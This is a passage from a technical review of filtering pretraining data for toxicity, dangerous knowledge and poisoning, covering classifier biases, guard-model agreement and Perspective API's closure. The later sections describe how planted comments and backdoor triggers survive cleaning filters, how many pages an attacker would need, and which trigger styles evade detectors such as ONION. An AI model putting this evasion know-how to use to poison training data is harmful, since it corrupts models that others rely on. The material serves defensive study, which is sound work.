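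The disadvantage is that the filter removes 5% of each language's documents whatever the true rate of toxic text. This limits even a perfect classifier. If a language has a million documents and 1% are toxic, removing 50,000 takes out at least 40,000 clean ones, so precision can't be higher than 20%. If 10% are toxic, at least 50,000 toxic documents remain, so recall can't be higher than 50%. A developer would need a labelled sample from each language to know which case applies.

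Apertus's filter also covers less of the training data than the 5% figure suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained on text in 1,811 languages but built toxicity classifiers for only nine. They exempted code, mathematics and two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, reasoning that earlier filters for educational content had already been selective. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first five trillion tokens of training, so that text skipped the toxicity filter.

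It is doubtful that a quality filter can replace a toxicity filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two classifiers to keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, then counted how many of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful remained. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of all sentences but kept more than 90% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText filter removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69.3% of the flagged ones. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which looked for educational value, may do better, but that needs testing.

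### How much each filter removes

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed technical reports and found that those on Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo, the model family that uses Dolma, describe toxicity classifiers. The T5, Falcon and Gemma reports describe word lists or similar rules. The later reports tend to give less detail, and few developers publish the scripts needed to repeat the filtering.

The two researchers therefore rebuilt seven filters and ran them on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. On average, each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the percentage of these mentions that each filter removed. The researchers use "post-colonial" for people with origins in formerly colonised countries, including minorities such as African Americans.

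| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText (Dolma's hate classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
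| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed text about women at higher rates than text about men, though the gap was tiny for Perspective API. Among samples about Western women, the occupation filtered out most often was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common occupations before filtering. Part of the gap therefore comes from removing sexual text, which a developer may well want to do.

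The classifiers also flagged different sentences. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective API flagged 459, while profanity-check, an open-source classifier, flagged 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective API did, but only 35.8% of those that fastText did. A developer who replaced fastText with profanity-check would remove a similar amount of text, but mostly different sentences.

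These rates don't apply to a whole corpus. Dolma's filters removed at least 5.5% of its web text, but its hate classifier removed less than 1% of the mentions here. The 5.5% figure includes text removed by the filter for sexual content, and it covers all kinds of sentences, not only those about people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

### An audit of filters and guard models

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They took sentences that mention gender or regional origin from a Common Crawl sample of 102,727 documents. They ran four filters (the two word lists, Dolma's fastText classifier, and the neural classifier HateBERT) and the three guard models on these sentences.

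They measured agreement between systems with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of sentences on which two systems agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each system flags 10% of sentences at random, they agree on 82%, because both leave most sentences unflagged. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

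MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more with the Shutterstock word list, at about 0.50, than with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. An 8-billion-parameter model's verdicts on web text can be surprisingly close to those of a list of sexual words, although the agreement may partly reflect how much sexual text the sample contained.

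The team also ran the guard models on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each model labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. Intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels, while Qwen3Guard's largest categories were nonviolent illegal acts and politically sensitive topics. The filters don't target any of these subjects, so a developer who wants to screen for them needs another tool.

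MD-Judge's verdicts reflect worse on the filters because 75.1% of them concerned stereotypes and toxic language, which three of the filters target. All four filters passed 2,948 such sentences. But MD-Judge is a guard model, and people checked only a small sample of its verdicts.

**Flag rates for groups of people.** The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

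| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBase | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Dolma's fastText | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
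| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that both filters and guard models over-flag mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans. The pattern is strong in the Shutterstock list and the guard models but absent or very small in the other three filters. Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

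It is unclear what the table's percentages are percentages of. The team writes that it calculated them on the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77.3%. The team also gives a combined set of 308,308 sentences, but its 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences add up to 329,869. The table can't be read as the share of all web sentences about a group that a filter would remove. In the earlier test, the Shutterstock list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions.

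Looking only at sentences that a filter has already flagged can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about nurses and 1,000 about plumbers. Filters flag 20 of the nurse sentences, 15 of them through a word list, and 40 of the plumber sentences, 20 of them through the same list. The list accounts for 75% of the flagged nurse sentences but only 50% of the flagged plumber sentences, even though it flagged fewer sentences about nurses.

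The earlier test, which counted all mentions, independently supports the finding about women, but the findings about transgender people and Central Americans lack such support and need to be checked on unselected text. The rates for Central Americans are suspiciously close to 100% in systems that otherwise disagree. This may be because many of those sentences share the same wording, as adverts on adult websites often do, but that is a guess.

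Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier flagged. But all four filters passed an advert for cannabis sweets that the students considered an invitation to drug use.

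The filters' precision is probably higher than the 11.5% found in the 500 sentences, by an unknown amount. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and false alarms are probably more common there than among sentences that every system flags. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, which is a different question from whether it is toxic.

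Two student annotators are too few to establish what people in general would keep. They agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa was only 0.46. Adverts for sex work were one source of disagreement. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as goods, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. No classifier can resolve that disagreement, so the developer has to choose a policy and document it.

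### Perspective API and its closure

Researchers have often relied on Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017, to score text for toxicity. It gives a short text scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of this definition, so the scores don't quite match it.

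Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, so the calculation above also applies to them. A score of 0.9 on ordinary web text therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of toxicity. The scorer processed only the first 501 characters of each input, about 85 words, or 15% of an average document in K2-V2's corpus.

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Researchers used it to filter pretraining data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Its developer, a Google subsidiary, published more documentation than most commercial providers. Once widely used benchmarks had adopted the service, researchers had good reason to use it too, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

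Using one service both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model hides the service's errors. If the service wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, and the evaluation then rates the model as less toxic for producing less of it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered a model's outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective API would not be used for both filtering and evaluation.

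Even before Jigsaw announced the closure, scores from different times were hard to compare because the company retrained the model without giving users version numbers. A corpus could look cleaner than an older one only because it was scored later. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test in which other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, with a newer version of the model. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The newer version also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark.

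Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective API's last day of service and says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access or higher quotas in February and will not help users move to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new corpus on the API's scale or check an old score.

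Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer can run a new classifier on the same texts and find the threshold that best reproduces the API's decisions. But the archive consists of toxicity datasets and benchmarks, so that threshold may be wrong for ordinary web pages. Developers who still have access should therefore score a random sample of their own corpus before the API closes, and record the date and threshold. These scores still won't be comparable with older ones that came from an earlier version of the API.

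### What can replace it

No tool directly replaces Perspective API. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so its definition of toxicity is much like Perspective API's. It covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, which would bring back the problem of silent updates. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma let a developer define harm in the prompt, and changing the prompt changes the scores.

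Some newer models can label text by any written policy. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that he says matches the accuracy of GPT-4o. He co-founded the company that uses it, and he tested the example in his article only on the posts he had used to build it. The approach still suits the disagreement over adverts for sex work, because the developer can change the written policy without retraining the model.

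Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear version numbers, along with human labels where possible. To save compute on a pretraining corpus, a developer can run a saved copy of a fastText or embedding classifier on every document and a guard model only on the documents it flags. If the classifier flags 5% of the documents, the guard model has 95% fewer to check. The guard model can correct false positives, such as the page about warts, but it can't catch what the classifier missed, such as the advert for cannabis sweets. The developer also has to label a random sample of the documents that the classifier passed, to estimate how much it missed.

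## Deciding what to do with text scored as toxic

A developer can handle text flagged as toxic in several ways. For example, a commenter on a cooking forum might call anyone who puts ketchup on eggs a moron. Removing the whole page is simple, but it also removes the recipes. Removing only the flagged tokens keeps the recipes, provided that a classifier can judge text that finely. A language model could rewrite the comment to keep the opinion without the abuse. A label, such as a marker inserted before the comment, would let the model learn from the text while also learning what kind of text it is. The developer could also leave the page unchanged and train the model to be polite later, so that the model has seen the behaviour it is supposed to avoid.

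Most experiments compare removal with leaving the corpus alone, so the evidence on the other options is thinner.

### What removal costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the corpus at a time. To test toxicity filters, they scored the documents in two corpora, C4 and the Pile, with Perspective API and removed those above one of five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest scores. They fine-tuned every model on each test task before measuring its performance, so any consistent difference had to come from pretraining. The table gives the results for C4 on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

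| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Removing the most toxic 2% of the text did not hurt performance, but lowering the threshold further caused growing losses. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, which is a problem for comment moderation tools. The model trained with the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic text, did best on every recognition test. Perspective API was used both to filter the corpus and to score the models' output, so the fall in toxic output may be smaller than it looks.

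Having less text may explain some of the question-answering losses, as Longpre and colleagues suggest, but it can't explain all of them, because a filter that removed 54% of C4 for low quality *raised* the average score by 0.7%. Part of the reason may be that text with a high toxicity score is often well written. In both corpora, such documents had higher quality scores than the less toxic ones. The books in the Pile were unusually profane and sexual, but also among its best prose. When Longpre and colleagues left out the books, about 7% of the Pile, toxic output fell by 6.2% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. Leaving out Wikipedia, only 2% of the Pile, raised toxic output by 4.2%, so the amount of clean text matters too.

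### Rewriting and labelling

Removing the same amount of randomly chosen clean text would help separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of losing any text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran that control on a small scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, using a corpus of about 100 million words that included children's books, subtitles and transcripts of adults talking to children. Training a small model on it takes about 30 hours of processor time. Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, and the vast majority of the 200 flagged sentences the team read were toxic. The team then trained the same kind of model on three altered versions of the corpus.

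| Change to the corpus | Stereotype bias | Grammar and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the toxic sentences | Small fall | Slight gain |
| Drop the toxic sentences | Clear fall | Slight loss |
| Drop the same number of non-toxic sentences | Smaller fall than from dropping toxic ones | Similar slight loss |

In this experiment, removing the toxic sentences reduced bias, and having less text reduced ability. The team discarded the 0.42% of sentences that the rewriting model could not clean up. They suspect that bias fell so little because the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases into the corpus.

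The bias tests measured whether a model preferred a stereotype to its opposite, not whether it wrote abuse. The models were also designed to fill in missing words rather than write text, and the repeat runs that Trhlik and colleagues describe were for a different experiment. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then checking those methods on larger models.

Rewriting seems most useful when text is scarce. On a web corpus, a large model would have to process every flagged sentence, possibly several percent of the text. Rewriting also does little against poisoning, because a faithful rewrite keeps any planted claim.

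There is less evidence on labelling. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, list control tokens for toxicity among earlier attempts to encourage good behaviour, but they don't test them. A control token is a marker that the developer adds to the training text. If one marker always comes before abusive text and another before ordinary text, the developer can later prompt the model with the marker for ordinary text. Labelling keeps all the data, and the model should still learn to recognise abuse.

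But the unwanted behaviour remains in the model, and anyone who learned the marker could try to call it up, much as an attacker uses a backdoor's trigger. The model would also learn the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier too often flags text about a group of people as toxic, the model may learn to associate that group with abuse.

### Keeping toxic text and training the behaviour later

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping some toxic text in training data. The researchers trained a series of models with increasing amounts of toxic data. Models trained on more of it were better at classifying toxic text, and their internal representation of toxicity overlapped less with their representations of other things. Suppressing toxicity inside the model should therefore interfere less with everything else.

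These models wrote more toxic text at first, but it was easier to reduce afterwards. However, too much toxic data in pretraining could make toxicity harder to steer, and the researchers could not say how much is best. The result therefore gives developers a reason to doubt that removing all toxic text is safest, but they can't derive a threshold from it. A developer who releases the model without later training would get the extra toxicity without the benefit.

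Later training may not remove all toxic behaviour. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still draw it out. The researchers wondered whether models memorise toxic examples or find them especially hard to unlearn. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* shows that including toxic text in pretraining can make later detoxification easier, but it does not show that detoxification is complete.

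### Why filtering works better for dangerous knowledge

The results are much more encouraging when the target is technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested the models on virology and similar subjects, using harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. The first flagged documents that contained enough terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. This flagged about 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and a classifier then selected which of those to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation of training the model, partly because it processed so few documents. In their strong version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

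They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the filtered data so that every model saw the same amount of text. When the models trained on filtered data judged each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. The team found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also resisted learning the missing kind of text, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of it across 10,000 steps. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Its effect quickly wore off even when the team fine-tuned on harmless Wikipedia text.

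Models pretrained on filtered data still answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Keeping a subject out of the pretraining corpus therefore does little good if the retrieval corpus supplies it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the papers to replace dangerous facts with false ones, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. They suspect that the rewritten papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on the tests.

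These successes are hard to reconcile with the evidence on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues note that in two earlier studies, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and one by Maini and colleagues, models trained on filtered data and then given safety training were sometimes less robust to attacks than those trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini's models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better.

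They speculate that this is because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so filtering out those documents leaves a gap, whereas rudeness is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words and the tone of an argument in a novel, and no filter will remove all of those. Understanding rudeness may also help a model avoid it, but a model doesn't need to understand a laboratory technique to avoid explaining it.

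The hypothesis fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues did not filter for both knowledge and tendencies in the same set of models, so differences in training could account for some of the contrast. If the hypothesis is right, planted false claims would behave more like knowledge than like rudeness, and removing the thirty pages about Lake Orrin should work well once a screen has found them.

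### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a long page contains two sentences that a developer wants to keep out of training, a document filter has to either drop the whole page or keep those sentences. Rathi and Radford tested a finer filter by trying to remove medical ability from models while keeping their ability in neighbouring subjects, especially biology. Medicine was again a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

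A classifier first marks which tokens in the corpus are medical. In ordinary training, a model predicts each token in turn, and the training program adjusts its parameters to reduce the errors. The researchers changed this in two ways:

- With *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the program ignores its errors in predicting them.
- With *removal*, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

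Masking leaves sentences intact for the model to use as context, but the model can still learn something from the masked content. Removing the content prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

To label tokens, they used a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features people can describe, and picked out about 600 medical features. They then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels, because running the tool on a whole corpus would take too much computation.

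In models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the token filter's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of the tokens. For the same damage to medical ability, the token filter did less damage to biology ability than a document filter. The document classifier had a better F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) at its own task, 0.94 against 0.89, so the token filter's advantage didn't come from a more accurate classifier.

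For a range of model sizes, they also calculated

slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_unfiltered

where C_filtered is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. In other words, the second model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

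Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

This seems to contradict the finding that filtering makes toxicity harder to recognise. The researchers' explanation is that a model without medical training only has to notice unfamiliar tokens to identify medical text. The words in an insult also appear in harmless text, so the model has to recognise how they are used. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

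The researchers expect token filtering to extend to tendencies as well, but their explanation gives a reason for doubt. Removing the token "moron" from the cooking forum would leave "has no taste" and the contempt. Filtering also became much less effective when the researchers flipped a small share of the labels at random. Toxicity classifiers often disagree with one another, so they make a weak starting point for labeling.

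### When unfiltered data did better

With enough computation, it may be best not to filter for quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The mildest filter, which required a couple of common English words, kept about half the sample. The strictest, a full quality filter called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the data as often as necessary, and measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections.

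The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones. But models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered ones after enough training. This is probably because a large model trained with ample computation has already learned most of what it can from a small, clean corpus, but can still learn something new from messy pages.

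The amount of training needed for unfiltered data to outperform filtered data grew quickly with the size of the sample. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered data would overtake data filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard filter, at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important below that level.

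They also added junk on purpose. Pages of random letters did little harm to the larger models. Pages of shuffled words even helped a 330-million-parameter model at most of the amounts they tried, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

These findings don't settle the question of planted data. The five filters screened for language, repetition and general quality, not toxicity or poison. The researchers judged the models by their average prediction error, which a backdoor planted with 250 documents would barely change. They suggest that a large model can process bad text in components that don't interfere with those for good text, which would explain its tolerance of junk but would not disable a backdoor. Repeating the corpus would also show the model each planted document several times, and none of these studies tested whether that makes an attack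 easier.

Mohri and colleagues themselves expect false statements to do harm, since a model trained on enough text that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France will learn that error. They argue that such text is rare, citing a small check of Common Crawl pages on four academic subjects, in which pages supporting the correct answers outnumbered those contradicting them by more than ten to one. But an attacker can choose a subject that hardly anyone has written about. Their models also had no post-training, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot built on unfiltered data would be harder to make polite.

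### Choosing by corpus and purpose

The table gives starting points. The advice on fine-tuning and retrieval is a judgement, because none of these experiments removed toxic text from fine-tuning or retrieval data.

| Corpus and purpose | Treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a chatbot that will have post-training | Remove only the documents with the highest scores, and train politeness later | Removing the top 2% cost nothing in the tests of Longpre and colleagues, and some toxic text can make later training easier |
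| Pretraining a model for release without post-training | Use a lower threshold and accept weaker question answering | No later training will reduce toxic output |
| Pretraining a model that will detect abuse | Keep toxic text | Heavy filtering weakened recognition |
| Pretraining on a small corpus | Rewrite flagged sentences and check a sample | Rewriting avoided the loss of ability that came with dropping sentences |
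| Pretraining without dangerous technical knowledge | Filter widely, by token if a good classifier exists | The gap in knowledge resisted later fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning an assistant | Score questions and answers separately, remove abusive answers, and keep harmful questions that lead to refusals | The model learns to imitate the answers |
| Retrieval for a public assistant | Leave abusive documents out, or label them and restrict who can search them | A model can use whatever it retrieves, even if its training data excluded the subject |
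| Any corpus with text that someone may have planted | Remove the whole document and check others from the same source, whatever the toxicity score | A few hundred documents can be enough, and rewriting may keep the planted claim |

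## Searching text for statistical signs of poisoning

A politely worded false claim gets a low toxicity score, so a developer who suspects poisoning needs other evidence, some of it statistical. Planted text may be garbled, appear on many pages at once, or link a particular phrase to one kind of answer. By the time a developer looks for these signs, ordinary cleaning has already removed some of the poison by accident.

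### What ordinary cleaning removes

Developers clean web text for reasons unrelated to poisoning. They strip out menus, drop very short or repetitive pages, keep the languages they want, and remove pages that a quality classifier scores poorly. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured what these steps do to planted text. Working on saved copies of Common Crawl pages rather than live websites, they replaced readers' comments with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, then ran each page through filters from the corpus behind Olmo 3.

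| Step | Share of pages with planted comments that survived it |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% |

Each percentage counts only the pages that reached that step, so the three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or 5.5%, of the pages with planted comments. That is a recall of 94.5%, but the filters also removed 92.8% of the pages that kept their natural comments, so they barely distinguished planted comments from real ones.

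The likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and 38 words under a long recipe hardly change the page's score. This explanation fits another of the team's tests, in which GPT-4.1 reworded the planted text over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The reworded text was not significantly more likely to survive. Removing duplicate documents made no difference either, presumably because every planted comment was on a different page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers extract comments separately from the main text and filter them more strictly.

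The team found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a 0.13% chance that a planted comment aimed at a random page would reach the training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor. The estimate comes from one set of filters, and other developers' filters may be stricter. Adverts did not offer another route into the corpus. The team found no text adverts among more than a million advert slots in the archive, because adverts load through scripts that the crawler doesn't run.

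Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | Documents | What remained after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | The gibberish, in 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The repetition, in 1.0% |
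| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger in 6.7%, the answer in 70.0% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 300 | The claim, in 65.3% |

Rewriting text removes poison that depends on strange wording but keeps most planted claims. In the third case, rewriting mostly broke the backdoor because it dropped the trigger, but it left the harmful text in the corpus.

### What the surviving text does to a model

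Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving comments matter by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing small amounts of poison. The poison always favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, as did the false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues had planted. Each model's score was how often it gave the higher probability to the rival that the poison favoured. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

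| Poison, as a share of tokens | Smallest model | Smallest, after instruction tuning | Largest model | Largest, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

In the largest model, most of the bias appeared at the lowest poisoning rate, and raising the rate a hundredfold added less than 8 points. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then removed most of the bias. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the added bias and the largest about 14%. The largest model kept none when the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer. The scores are based on 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of rivals, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

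The bias persisted through post-training in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, and it is unclear why the results differ. Either way, a pretrained model released without instruction tuning has the full bias.

### Four checks on the text itself

Developers can add checks that look directly for poisoned text. One uses perplexity and another uses embeddings. A near-duplicate check looks for text that recurs with small changes, and a fourth check looks for phrases that nearly always appear with one kind of answer.

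Which check works depends on how the poison operates. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by a word, backdoors triggered by a type of situation, and attacks with no trigger. The table gives a judgement of what each check can be expected to find.

| Planted text | Perplexity | Near-duplicates | Phrases | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger phrase | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Often |
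| Fluent answers after a trigger phrase | Only if the phrase is odd | Only if copied | Yes | Rarely |
| Behaviour triggered by a style or topic | No | Only if copied | Rarely | Sometimes |
| A false claim copied across pages | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A false claim reworded on every page | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

#### Perplexity

If p is the probability that a language model gives to each token in a text of N tokens,

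perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p) ÷ N)

The developer computes perplexity for a sample of ordinary documents and flags anything well above their usual range. Because perplexity is averaged over a whole document, a short abnormal passage can go undetected. Suppose a 1,000-token page has a perplexity of 20, and someone replaces 20 of its tokens with gibberish whose perplexity is 5,000. The page's perplexity rises only to about 22. Scoring the page in short windows would expose the gibberish, but would also flag more part numbers, tables and lines of dialect.

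ONION, a method from 2021, applies the same idea to single words. It deletes each word in turn, recomputes the perplexity, and treats a word as suspicious if deleting it makes the text much more predictable. This works best on triggers that are odd strings of letters. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on four question-answering datasets with 10% poison. It used four kinds of trigger: odd strings, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the prompt, and a question rewritten in the style of the Bible. With ONION in place, the attack success rate was still above 80% in 11 of the 16 combinations. It was above 92% in all four that used the biblical style, where no single word is out of place. ONION also deleted words that mattered, and accuracy on clean questions fell by between 8 and 25 percentage points.

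#### Near-duplicates

Programs that look for repeated text usually break each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, called shingles. The similarity of two documents is

J = number of shingles in both ÷ number of shingles in either

Nobody can compute J for every pair among billions of documents. Instead, the program passes each shingle through a hash function, which turns it into an apparently random number, and keeps only the smallest result for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is J. Using 100 different functions gives every document a signature of 100 numbers. The program then splits the signatures into 20 groups of five and compares only documents that match on a whole group. The chance of it comparing a given pair is

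1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰

which is 99.96% when J is 0.8 but about 5% when J is 0.3. Changing one word can break five shingles, so thorough rewording brings J close to zero. The check would find the thirty pages about Lake Orrin if their owner had copied one text, but not if each page made the claim in its own words. Networks that republish the same articles, as the Pravda sites do with Russian state media, should show up well.

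The check has to cover paragraphs as well as pages. In Graf and colleagues' training experiments, the lowest rate of poison for the largest model came to about 520,000 tokens, drawn from only 40 short texts. If each text had about 50 tokens, it appeared in the corpus roughly 260 times. A paragraph check would have found that repetition easily, but a page check could miss it if the paragraphs were scattered under different articles.

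Ordinary deduplication keeps one copy of each text and does not record how many copies there were. A poison screen uses that number as evidence, along with whether the sites have a good reason to share the text. Licences, press releases and famous quotations legitimately appear on thousands of sites, so someone has to review the groups of matching texts.

#### Phrases that go with one kind of answer

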